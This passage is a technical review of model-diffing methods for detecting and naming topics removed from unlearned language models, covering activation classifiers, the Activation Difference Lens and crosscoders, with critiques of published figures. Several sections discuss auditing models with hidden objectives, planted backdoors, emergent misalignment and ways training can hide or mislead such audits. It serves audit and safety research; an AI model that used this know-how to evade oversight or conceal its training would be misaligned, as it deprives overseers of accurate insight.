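A classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal which direction separates the models, so Chen and colleagues also looked for one directly. They had both models write 100-token answers to 3,000 MMLU questions and collected the activations from one place in the network as the rows of a matrix. After subtracting the average row ā, they computed the matrix's singular vectors. These differ from the singular vectors of the weight change ΔW, since they describe how activations vary across answers. The first, q₁, is the direction of greatest variation. Each activation a then gives one number,

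(a − ā) · q₁

and the plots show how these numbers are distributed for each model. Where the two distributions sit apart, the difference between the models is one of the main ways in which the activations vary. Chen and colleagues call such a shift a spectral fingerprint.

Under NPO, the last layer's activations separated clearly along q₁ in all four models. Under RMU, they showed no visible separation there. The shift appeared further back, in the feed-forward blocks that RMU had changed:

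| Model | Layers RMU changed | Clearest separation along q₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 5–7 | Layer 7, down-projection; slight |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5–7 | Layer 7, down-projection; clearer |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8–10 | Layer 10, gate-projection |
| Yi-34B | 13–15 | Layers 13, 14 and 15, down-projection; strongest in 13 and 14 |

The down-projection is the last step of a feed-forward block and writes the block's result into the residual stream, so an observer could apply the logit lens to the direction found in Zephyr-7B, despite the lens's weakness in early layers. The gate-projection is an earlier step that controls how much each of the block's internal units contributes. The direction found in Qwen2.5-14B lies in the block's internal space and would first have to pass through the rest of the block. Chen and colleagues didn't translate any of these directions into tokens, so their fingerprints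 remain unlabelled.

Whatever layer 7 adds to the residual stream stays there through the last layer unless a later layer cancels it. Later layers also take the altered stream as input, which changes what they add. Chen and colleagues looked for the result at the last layer using supervised UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points non-linearly onto a plane. It separated the original and RMU activations in all four models. They conclude that the final activations lie on a low-dimensional curved surface, where the original and RMU models occupy different regions.

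The classifiers' accuracy on new questions is better evidence that the shift reaches the last layer than the plots are, because supervised UMAP uses the labels to place the points. Both results are compatible with a linear separation. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along q₁ and only 0.1 along some other direction, and that unlearning moves them by 1 along that other direction. A plot along q₁ would not show the shift, but a threshold on the other direction would separate the models almost perfectly. An appendix to the same paper describes the traces as "more linearly separable in activation space" than in text. A linear classifier would help to decide whether the separation is linear, but Chen and colleagues report none. The answer matters to an observer who averages δ, because the average keeps a shift that is common to all texts, while shifts whose direction varies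 from text to text tend to cancel out.

### Detecting and naming in the data

The classifier has only two labels, so it cannot name the removed topic, which would require an open set of answers or at least a list of candidates. In work on image generators, *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* treats identifying the erased concept as a separate task. Its method, TRACER, uses released weights to search a large vocabulary for the erased concepts and estimate how many there are, without generating an image. The comparable measure for language models is the five-point scale in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, on which an answer containing nothing correct about the training objective scores 1. The answer "This model has been unlearned" would score very low on this scale.

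All eight unlearned models in the experiment had lost the same topics, so the accuracies can't show whether a classifier learned to detect the unlearning method, the missing biosecurity knowledge, or further training of any kind. Separating these possibilities would require models that had unlearned other topics and a control model fine-tuned on ordinary data.

Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on one model's activations and tested it on another's. The test used an equal mix of WMDP and MMLU questions, and all the unlearned models were produced with RMU.

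| Tested on | Trained on Zephyr-7B | Trained on Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on Qwen2.5-14B | Trained on Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 99.9% | 58.0% | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 99.6% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 49.0% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Yi-34B | 98.9% | 52.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The high figures are surprising because a direction that represented virology in Zephyr-7B should be meaningless in Yi-34B. The models' activation vectors also differ in length, so Chen and colleagues had to compress the longer ones or pad the shorter ones with zeros. The signal that carries over at 99% is probably cruder than the topic, such as a change in the overall pattern of the activations.

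A classifier that labelled every WMDP answer correctly and guessed on every MMLU answer would score 75%. The Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B classifiers, which scored near 75%, may therefore have detected nothing in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unrelated questions.

The experiment that comes closest to naming the removed topic is Chen and colleagues' forget-data detection. It tests whether a prompt belongs to the removed topic, given a model already known to be unlearned. It uses next-token probabilities instead of activations, and one of its four statistics is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. RMU raised Zephyr-7B's entropy from 1.96 to 3.88 on WMDP questions but only from 3.37 to 3.48 on MMLU questions. NPO lowered it to almost zero on WMDP questions. Chen and colleagues set their criteria using the NPO version of Zephyr-7B and applied them to the other models,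 where accuracy exceeded 70% on an equal mix of related and unrelated prompts. The published statistics probably contain at least one error, because the entries for Qwen2.5-14B under NPO are identical to the original model's, although NPO had cut that model's biosecurity score by 41 points.

In principle, an observer could use this method to identify the removed topic by running passages on every subject through both models and reading the ones it flags. At 70% accuracy, though, the flagged passages would be nearly useless. If 1 passage in 1,000 concerns the removed topic and the method errs 30% of the time on both relevant and irrelevant passages, it flags about 300 irrelevant passages for every 0.7 relevant ones. Ranking passages by the size of the change might work much better than a yes-or-no criterion, but Chen and colleagues don't report a ranking. Their test also included only two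 kinds of prompt, one of which was about the removed topic.

They nonetheless argue that detection opens the way to recovering the forgotten content, because an adversary could concentrate further fine-tuning or jailbreaks on the models identified as unlearned. They ran no such attack, and their measurements support only the claim that unlearned models can be detected. Detection is useful to someone with many models of unknown history and no originals to compare them with, and the transfer results suggest that a classifier trained on other models would sometimes work for them. Someone who has the original model can already tell from the weights that the two differ. In both cases, they would still have to decide which subject to fine-tune on.

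## Narrow fine-tuning experiments with the Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) produces words and passages, so it can point to a subject that nobody listed as a candidate. Minder and colleagues built it to find out what a model had learned in narrow fine-tuning. On most of the 33 models they tested, an AI agent using ADL identified the subject at least roughly. None of these models had unlearned anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about unlearned models.

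### From activation differences to words

ADL begins with 10,000 passages of the general text that models pretrain on. The observer runs both models on each passage and records their activations at the first five tokens, in the middle layer. Subtracting, then averaging over the passages, gives one vector for each position j from 0 to 4:

δ̄ⱼ = average over passages x of [h′ⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x)]

Averaging the activation differences across passages cancels most of what varies between them and leaves the part of the change that appears regardless of topic. The first five tokens of a passage contain little information about its topic.

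Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations. They also tried four depths on two small models. Token lists became more relevant with depth and were best at the last layer, while steering worked best from the middle. *Diff Mining* (2026), a later method, compares only the two models' logits.

The observer then translates each vector into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, an earlier technique that uses the model's own later layers for the translation. Patchscope's prompt maps words to themselves ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a lone question mark. A model that has picked up the pattern tends to repeat whatever is in the last position. The observer replaces the question mark's activation with λδ̄, a scaled copy of the average difference, and reads the model's next-token probabilities. If δ̄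 represents cakes, "cake" should rank near the top.

The result depends heavily on λ. Minder and colleagues first scale δ̄ to the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations in that layer, leaving out the first three tokens, whose activations are often abnormally long. They then try 30 values of λ between 0.5 and 200. GPT-5 mini compares the resulting token lists and picks the value that gives the largest set of tokens with related meanings. Words from the prompt also tend to appear in the list. To filter them out, Minder and colleagues repeat the procedure with three sets of words and keep only the tokens that rank among the top 16,384 every time.

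This scaling step matters for unlearning because it discards the length of the difference. Even a very faint shift becomes a full-sized activation, so ADL can read it if its direction is clean. The step can also make noise look meaningful, because choosing the most coherent of 30 lists makes any vector look as coherent as it can. The choice of multiple is also unreliable. When Minder and colleagues had three language models choose it, the models' agreement was only 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

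Finally, the observer steers the fine-tuned model with αδ̄ while it answers 20 everyday requests. For each of three prompts, an automatic search looks for the highest strength at which a grader finds at least eight of the model's ten answers coherent. The steering strength α is the average of these three values.

### How Minder and colleagues scored the readouts

The simpler score, token relevance, is the share of the top 20 tokens that relate to the fine-tuning subject. GPT-5 mini labels each token as relevant or not, given a description of the subject and a list of the most frequent distinctive words in the training data. It does this three times, with the tokens in shuffled order, and a token counts only if it is labeled relevant all three times. The reported score is the highest share across the five positions.

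With Patchscope, between 20% and 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of training. The average activations of the original and fine-tuned models, read the same way without subtraction, scored far lower. GPT-5 mini gave higher scores than two other graders, but the gap held with all three. Because the grader is given the answer, the score measures whether the topic is present in the list, and a reader without the answer may miss it. For example, a reader who doesn't know the topic is cake may overlook four culinary words among sixteen unrelated ones.

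The agent, GPT-5, is a better test of that. It receives the top 20 tokens from both token methods at all five positions, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It can then question the models, with each interaction sending one prompt to both. It is told that the trained behaviour may be subtle or hidden, but is given no hint of the subject. Finally, it describes the fine-tuning objective. A comparison agent follows the same rules and sees the unsteered answers, but not the ADL results.

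GPT-5 mini grades each description from 1, for nothing correct, to 5. It has the true objective and a rubric for each of the four kinds of model:

| Kind | Models | What fine-tuning taught | Grade 2 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Invented facts on one of five subjects, from synthetic documents | The rough topic | More than 75% of the key facts in general form, and at least 25% exactly |
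| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or money, which also makes the model behave badly elsewhere | The rough topic, or that the model gives advice in a peculiar way | The topic, and that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | A love of cats, picked up from lists of numbers | Anything to do with animals | That the model learned to love a specific animal |
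| Taboo | 6 | To give hints about a secret word without saying it | A guess in the word's neighbourhood | The guessing game and the word |

A score of 2 is easy to get. In the rubric for false facts, "business strategy" counts as the rough topic of documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes. By that standard, "life sciences" would probably pass for a model that had unlearned virology. A 3 requires the exact topic and at least one of the facts in general form, which is closer to what an auditor would want.

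### Results on the 33 models

Minder and colleagues ran each agent five times on every model and averaged the grades. They also ran GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that doesn't reason before answering, once.

| Agent | ADL results | Interactions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | No | 50 | 39% | 1% |
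| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | No | 50 | 12% | 6% |

With five interactions, GPT-5 missed the broad objective in only three models. It did nearly as well with no interactions, so most of its information came from the ADL results rather than from questioning the models. The 1% in the third row may be a share of individual runs, or about two of 165. It can't be a share of models, since one model out of 33 would be 3%.

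Oddly, the weaker agent earned more 4s with ADL than the stronger one. This may be partly because the weaker agent's figures come from a single run. Agents occasionally found the right pattern and earned a very high grade, and averaging over five runs dilutes such successes. I therefore put little weight on the exact share of 4s, and more on the large gap between grades with and without ADL, which appears for both agents. In a statistical model fitted to the grades, including those from runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, access to ADL was the strongest positive influence.

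The gap varied between the four kinds of model. The comparison agent did very well on the Taboo models, whose replies make it clear that they are playing a guessing game. ADL helped most where ordinary questions were unlikely to touch the subject. For instance, asking a model for a joke reveals nothing about invented facts on a drug's approval, unless steering has pushed the joke towards medicine.

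The cat model was fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, yet its Patchscope list contained "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned the joke about a barista into one about a cosy cat coffee. The agent identified the love of cats without querying the models. The activation difference therefore reflected a preference that the training text never mentioned. This is encouraging for unlearning, which also aims to change the model rather than teach it words to repeat, but the result comes from only one model.

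The trace also doesn't depend on LoRA, the technique used to train most of the 33 models. LoRA restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. When Minder and colleagues trained three small models with all weights free to change, the traces were slightly stronger. In Gemma 3 1B, relevant tokens appeared in the fine-tuned model's activations even before the original model's activations were subtracted.

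### Token positions and the pretrained model

In measurements at positions up to the 128th token, the trace extended beyond the opening of a passage, though later positions generally held less information. The most informative position differed between models and subjects. When the agent received results from only one position, its grades were about the same for each of the first few positions and more variable after that, so an observer loses little by skipping the search for the best position.

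An observer may also lack the exact model that the developers started from, which is usually a chat model built from a pretrained one. To imitate this situation, Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with their pretrained ancestors for five subjects on Qwen3 1.7B and a small Llama 3.2 model. δ̄ therefore reflected all of chat training as well as the false facts. Token relevance and steering both weakened, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

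So a few tens of thousands of documents about cakes or concrete outweighed the much broader training that turned a pretrained model into an assistant. If unlearning leaves a trace as strong as training on false facts does, someone investigating an unlearned model could use a related ancestor in place of a missing original.

### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues propose that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in a cake corpus is about cakes, so a model can lower its training loss by always representing "this is about cakes", even before processing any text. Because the corpus has no documents on other topics, training doesn't penalise this constant representation.

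To test this, they removed the habit and measured how well the model then predicted text. Let P be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying along δ̄:

P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

They ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation h′ with

h̃ = P h + (I − P) h′

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The new activation agrees with the original model along δ̄ and with the fine-tuned model in every other direction. If δ̄ lies along the first axis, the original activation is (1, 3, 1) and the fine-tuned one is (5, 2, 1), the result is (1, 2, 1). The causal effect of the direction is then the change in loss:

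effect = loss with h̃ − loss with h′

A positive effect means the fine-tuned model predicts worse without its shift along δ̄, so the shift helped prediction on that text, while a negative effect means the shift hurt it.

Replacing an activation's component along any direction could do some damage, so the experiment needed a baseline. Random vectors are too weak a baseline because they may have little effect on the later layers. Minder and colleagues instead used differences between the original model's activations at pairs of random positions in chat text, which are directions the model uses. Sixty-four such differences had effects close to zero in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2.

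On the fine-tuning documents, δ̄ had a clearly positive effect in all three models tested. On ordinary pretraining text, its effect was negative for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2, which is consistent with overfitting because the shift helps on the training subject and hurts elsewhere. For Gemma 3 1B, the effect on ordinary text was slightly positive but no larger than the baseline. Minder and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned Gemma having drifted so far from the original that any replacement is disruptive. The Gemma result is not evidence for or against overfitting.

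These tests cover only false facts, averaged over three subjects, in small models. It is not known whether the bad-advice, cat and Taboo models acquired their traces in the same way, and Minder and colleagues write that the underlying mechanism remains unclear. They also tried deleting the five δ̄ directions from the activations throughout training so that the model couldn't use them. The trace shrank only modestly, presumably because the model learned to use other directions instead.

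### Where the trace fades

If the trace comes from a subject shared by all the training documents, it should fade as training becomes more varied, and it did. In the broadest case, chat tuning, Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models, using public chat data in place of the developers' own. The results were no better than the baselines except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, all phrases like "under the circumstance" and "on the basis of". Without the developers' training data, no one can tell whether these tokens are meaningful.

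Three intermediate cases were versions of a general image-and-text model adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. Their training examples were much more varied than those of the other fine-tunes. ADL's token lists and steering showed almost nothing, but the agent could still describe the objective in some cases. With ADL and no interactions, it clearly did better than the comparison agent with 50 interactions. With five interactions, it did only about as well as the comparison agents. It often identified the right subject from the ADL results, then lost track of it while questioning the models. Because it couldn't send images, it described pictures in words and asked both models to comment, and they gave similar answers.

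In the most informative experiment for unlearning, Minder and colleagues kept the number of false-fact documents at 40,000 and added ordinary web text, from a tenth as many passages to twice as many. They also measured how firmly each model believed the false facts, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task in which the model reasons about a true and a false account.

| Ordinary passages per false-fact document | Trace | Belief in the false facts |
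|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Much weaker in all three models; at the baseline in Llama 3.2 1B | Fell most in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 1 | No agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting | Lower, but much less so in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B |
| 2 | Steering close to the baseline in all three models; a few relevant tokens left in Qwen3 1.7B | The same pattern |

In Llama 3.2 1B, some of the lost trace may reflect weaker learning. The other two models still learned most of what the documents taught while the trace faded, so an observer who relies on ADL could miss a subject that a model has learned, because its activations on unrelated text may not reveal it. Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace, but it weakened the models' belief in the documents' content too.

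It is less certain whether mixing in ordinary data removes the bias completely. The abstract on the conference page for *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* states that it does, but the full paper claims only that mixing mostly removes it. Some evidence suggests that part of the bias remains. Models trained on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat kept part of their trace, and the agent's grades on them stayed above those of the best comparison agent. In models trained with two ordinary passages per document, the causal effect of δ̄ on the false-fact documents fell to about half its former size.

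### From added content to removed content

Searches of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no run of ADL on an unlearned model and its original. The code is public and so are several unlearned models, so the experiment would be cheap. Until someone runs it, the case for using ADL on unlearned models rests on an argument:

1. Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text.
2. The shift stands for whatever the training examples have in common.
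3. Unlearning is narrow fine-tuning.
4. The examples used in unlearning have the removed topic in common.
5. ADL can put the shift into words whether fine-tuning has added a topic or removed one.
6. Therefore ADL, run on an unlearned model and its original, names the removed topic.

The 33 models are good evidence for premises 1 and 2, but all of them learned by raising the probability of their training text, and readability may depend on the training method as well as the data. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compared 19 models with planted quirks and found that the training recipe was the main factor in how readily the logit lens revealed the quirk from a model's own activations. Models trained with Direct Preference Optimization, the method that NPO adapts, scored higher than those trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. That result concerns a single model's activations,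 and it isn't clear that the recipe matters as much once the original model's activations are subtracted.

Unlearning trains on a narrow forget set, but nearly all methods also train on a retain set. A method that draws one retain text for every forget text uses the same 1:1 ratio at which the agents failed. Mixing in ordinary text only rewards the model for predicting that text well, so its activations can still change. RMU's retain loss goes further by penalising changes to the activations on retain text. Petrowitsch and colleagues report a similar effect with planted backdoors. When training penalised the model for departing from the original on text without the trigger, the words of the hidden behaviour dropped far down ADL's lists.

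A penalty that only shortened δ̄ would not harm ADL, because Patchscope and steering restore its length. The backdoor result suggests that in practice the penalty also degrades the direction of δ̄.

Retain losses on outputs, such as those used with NPO, may also leave more of a trace after removal than after addition. Suppose that the topic's words make up 1 in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, and that the model predicts them at that rate. Adding 6 to their logits everywhere raises their combined probability to about 4% and the average loss on ordinary text by about 0.04. Subtracting 6 everywhere raises that loss by only about 0.0005, because the model already rarely predicted those words. Suppressing the topic everywhere therefore raises the loss about 80 times less than promoting it equally strongly, though both would be equally visible in a difference in logits. If NPO does this, ordinary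 text would reveal the topic even though the model had trained on plenty of such text. But the model could instead learn to suppress the words only where they are likely to come up.

Fine-tuning on a cake corpus rewards a model for representing cakes on every document. RMU's loss instead rewards moving activations towards the same random vector on every forget text. The overfitting account therefore predicts a constant shift towards that vector, which decodes to noise. Developers could even choose what the shift decodes to by choosing the target vector. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), using a truthfulness vector as the RMU target made models more truthful during unlearning. An observer who ran ADL on such a model might find words about truth and conclude that the training was about truth.

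The negative end of an RMU difference should contain the topic on forget text, but ADL looks at the worst possible place for it. Many models put the same start marker before every text. At that position the activation h is identical for a virology paper and a recipe, so the two losses compete over a single vector:

‖δ − (c·u − h)‖² + α‖δ‖²

This is smallest when δ = (c·u − h)/(1 + α). Here h is the activation of a start marker, which has nothing to do with virology, so neither δ nor −δ can reveal the topic. The next four tokens contain a little more information about it, but ordinary passages rarely open like virology papers. The calculation ignores the weights that all positions share, which could carry some of the topic back to the start. Even so, for RMU, later positions and longer passages seem more likely to reveal the topic than the first five tokens.

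Looking for a removed topic means testing −δ̄ as well as δ̄. This is trivial for the logit lens because, in the model families that Minder and colleagues tested, the final normalisation only rescales the vector, so −δ̄ gives the same list of tokens in reverse order. Patchscope and steering pass the vector through the remaining layers, so reversing the input doesn't simply reverse the output. Minder and colleagues used only positive multiples of δ̄, so with these two methods ADL as published would examine only the direction that RMU fills with noise. An observer would have to run both methods again with −δ̄.

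ADL runs Patchscope and steering in the fine-tuned model, which makes sense when that model encodes more information about the subject. After unlearning, the original model encodes more. Under RMU, the choice of model may make little difference, because on Zephyr-7B all the changed weights lie before the middle layer, where ADL inserts its vector. NPO can change every layer, including those that would have to turn −δ̄ into the word "virus", so with NPO the observer should insert the vector into the original model.

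The middle layer may also be the wrong place to look, since the models in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* diverged only in the later layers. The study concludes that unlearning mainly alters the final steps before the output and leaves the underlying knowledge largely intact. The natural replacement would be token lists from the last layer, which were the most relevant when Minder and colleagues compared depths.

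ADL's advantage over simple questioning may also shrink. An agent with 50 prompts had little chance of finding invented facts about Roman concrete, but it could find a lost MMLU subject such as virology by asking about each subject in turn. Such an unlearned model is therefore more like the Taboo models, on which the agent without ADL did well.

These points suggest that ADL as published would probably fail on an RMU model. It has a better chance with NPO if the observer reads the last layer, reverses the sign of the activation difference and uses the original model for the translation. Both predictions are based on the methods' loss functions and on experiments with models that learned something new.

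## Crosscoder studies of original and unlearned models

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) reduces each token position to one average vector, so a topic that comes up in one passage per thousand almost disappears. A crosscoder breaks activations into thousands of concepts and compares the two models concept by concept, so a rare topic can have its own concept. Unlike ADL, crosscoders have been tested directly on unlearned models. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained them on three models before and after RMU.

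### One encoder and two decoders

A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a long list called the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, which ideally stands for one concept. Models seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, and a sparse dictionary can separate them because any given text involves only a few. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to two models that share one dictionary.

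Take one token of a text, with activation h in the original model and h′ in the unlearned one. The encoder reads both vectors and gives each latent j a strength zⱼ, which is zero for most latents. Two decoders then rebuild the activations from the same strengths:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

ĥ′ = z₁d′₁ + z₂d′₂ + … + b′

Here dⱼ is latent j's vector in the original model, d′ⱼ is its vector in the unlearned model, and b and b′ are constants. Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders to minimise the reconstruction loss, averaged over tokens:

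‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖²

If all latents could be active at once, the crosscoder could rebuild the activations without any single latent meaning much. BatchTopK prevents this with a budget. For a batch of n tokens, it scores every latent at every token by

zⱼ · (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

and keeps only the n·k highest scores. With k = 100, a batch of 1,000 tokens shares 100,000 active latents, so a dense technical sentence can use more of them than a plain one. The score favours shared latents, because a latent that contributes equally to both models scores twice as high as one that makes the same contribution to only one.

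### Decoder norms

If only the original model uses a latent, the unlearned model's decoder has no need for that latent's vector, and training keeps it short. The lengths, or norms, of the two vectors therefore indicate which model the latent belongs to. A common measure is the unlearned model's share of the total:

rⱼ = ‖d′ⱼ‖ / (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

A latent with norm 1.0 in the original model and 0.1 in the unlearned model has r = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. An r near 0 marks a latent as specific to the original model, an r near 1 as specific to the unlearned model, and an r near 0.5 as shared. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) interprets r the same way for other pairs of models.

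Cut-offs depend on the formula. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.05 for the latent above. They count values up to 0.1 as specific to the pretrained model, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and 0.9 or more as specific to the chat model. A latent with norms 1.0 and 0.15 would count as specific to the original model on their scale, where its value is 0.075, but its r of 0.13 is above the 0.1 cut-off.

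To name a removed topic, an observer would look for latents with r near 0, but RMU could hide them. In the earlier three-dimensional example, RMU moved the activation on a virology text from (4, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 6). A single latent can reconstruct both activations, with d = (4, 1, 0) and d′ = (0, 0, 6). These vectors have norms 4.1 and 6, so r is 0.59 and the latent counts as shared, even though the vectors are at right angles.

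The crosscoder could also use two latents, one for the virology content with r = 0 and another for the random vector with r = 1. This takes two places in the budget instead of one, but real passages activate many latents, so the extra one may make little difference, and either arrangement could emerge. Measuring the cosine similarity between dⱼ and d′ⱼ would reveal the single-latent arrangement, which the norms alone don't reveal.

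### Latent scaling

Early crosscoders enforced sparsity with an L1 penalty, which adds zⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖) to the loss instead of limiting how many latents can be active. Minder, Dumas and colleagues identified two ways this penalty makes a shared latent look specific to one model.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent always fires with strength 1 and should contribute 1.0 to the original model's activation and 0.4 to the unlearned model's. With a penalty of 0.8 per unit of length, the loss for a target x and a decoder norm d is

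(x − d)² + 0.8d

This is smallest at d = x − 0.4, or at d = 0 if x − 0.4 is negative. The norms are then 0.6 and 0, so r = 0. The unlearned model still has 40% of the latent, but r = 0 makes it seem to belong to the original model alone.

The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, one for each model, that fire on the same texts. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage this split, since z‖d‖ + z‖d′‖ = z(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖), the same penalty as for a single shared latent. Under BatchTopK, the split takes up two places in the budget of active latents instead of one. BatchTopK also has no penalty that pushes small decoder norms to zero.

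Latent scaling tests whether a latent is as specific as its norms suggest. For a latent that looks specific to the original model, the observer takes its vector d from that model and finds the multiple that best fits the unlearned model's activations:

β′ = the β that minimises Σ ‖β z d − h′‖², which is Σ z (d · h′) / (‖d‖² Σ z²)

The sums run over tokens. Repeating the fit with h gives β for the original model, and the ratio β′/β estimates how much of the concept remains. In the shrinkage example, β is 1.0/0.6 and β′ is 0.4/0.6, so the ratio is 0.4, the correct value. To find out which artefact caused a false result, Minder, Dumas and colleagues fit the same vector separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction, which would reveal decoupling, and to the reconstruction error, which would reveal shrinkage.

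They tried both kinds of crosscoder on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test, while most of the corresponding BatchTopK latents passed. They also added chat-specific latents to the pretrained model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the most chat-specific norms, the upper half closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, and the lower half closed 6%. Over whole responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the dictionary did.

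This supports using norms with BatchTopK, but mainly for latents specific to the newer model. Unlearning should produce latents specific to the older model, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues left relatively unexplored.

### MNEME on three RMU models

Kassem and colleagues built MNEME (Model diffiNg for Evaluating Mechanistic Effects) to find side effects, meaning abilities that a model loses unintentionally. In their unlearning experiment, they applied RMU to Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B, using the settings of Li and colleagues, until accuracy on WMDP was about 30%, with general ability at about 52%.

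For each pair they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the activations at layer 14, with k = 100 and a dictionary 32 times as long as the activation vector. Smaller dictionaries gave broader concepts, such as "statistics" instead of "statistical significance". They trained on about 200 million tokens sampled at random from the Pile, a large public text collection. The crosscoders explained over 95% of the variance in the activations, and fewer than 15% of the latents were inactive.

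The remaining steps turn latents into a list of subjects:

1. Decoder norms mark each latent as specific to the original model, specific to the unlearned model, or shared.
2. Llama 3.1 70B reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and describes in a sentence what they have in common.
3. A language model shortens the description to a category of one or two words, such as "religion".
4. Once all categories are final, Kassem and colleagues match each one to the MMLU subject closest in meaning.

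MNEME also has a version of latent scaling, but Kassem and colleagues didn't use it on the unlearned models because the decoder norms already separated the latents clearly. The printed formula fits each model's activations with that model's own decoder vector. If a latent had a decoder norm of 1.0 in one model and 0.1 in the other, and reconstructed both models' activations perfectly, it would therefore get the same coefficient in both and look unchanged.

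They compared MNEME with two baselines. One picked subjects at random, and the other was GPT-4o, which listed subjects that seemed related to the unlearned domain. The text and the bar chart of the published paper differ for one model:

| Model | MNEME, text | MNEME, chart | Random | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Zephyr-7B | 98% | 88% | 47% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 92% | 47% | 45% |

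The abstract gives "up to 95%", which matches neither maximum. Kassem and colleagues attribute the lower score on Llama 3 8B, the largest model, to its more entangled representations, but if the chart is right, Zephyr-7B has the lowest score. The preprint of *Reviving Your MNEME* reports the same accuracies but defines the score more loosely. Its abstract also claimed that retraining on passages that strongly activate the latents partly reverses the side effects. The published abstract omits this, so the claim should carry little weight.

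### What the accuracy measures

The published definition is

accuracy = (degraded MMLU subjects that MNEME listed) / (all degraded MMLU subjects)

This is recall, the share of the correct answers that a method finds. Recall doesn't penalize wrong answers, so listing all 57 subjects would score 100%. MNEME might list nearly all of them by chance. The smallest of the three dictionaries has about 98,000 latents, and if only 1 in 200 were specific to one model, about 490 latents could match the 57 subjects. Kassem and colleagues don't report how many subjects MNEME listed for the unlearned models, or its precision, which is the share of listed subjects that were correct.

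For the same reason, the random baseline is uninformative. A method that includes each subject with probability p finds a share p of the degraded subjects on average, so a score of 47% only shows that p was about one half. A fair baseline would list as many subjects as MNEME did. If MNEME listed 54 of the 57, for example, a random list of 54 would score 95% on average.

The paper does give precision, recall and F1 (their harmonic mean), all as percentages, for a different experiment. Kassem and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with a version fine-tuned to write insecure code, which also made it behave badly on other subjects. They scored MNEME on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on identifying the harmful behaviours.

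| Test | Method | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MNEME | 92.2 | 74.0 | 91.5 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Random | 50.0 | 67.0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 46.2 | 63.2 | 100 | 46.2 |
| Harmful behaviour | MNEME | 68.2 | 81.1 | 100 | 68.2 |
| Harmful behaviour | Random | 49.7 | 66.1 | 49.7 | 100 |
| Harmful behaviour | GPT-4o | 27.9 | 43.6 | 100 | 27.9 |

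Accuracy on MMLU-Pro is defined as before, so it should equal recall. It does for both baselines, but MNEME has 92.2% accuracy and 63.0% recall. If 63.0% is correct, its lead over the random baseline falls from 42 points to 13. The random baseline can have 100% precision only if every category counts as degraded, but then MNEME's precision would also be 100%, not 91.5%. The introduction also reports 50% for the insecure-code experiment, while the table reports 68.2%. These errors don't directly concern the unlearned models, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences in the paper's other figures.

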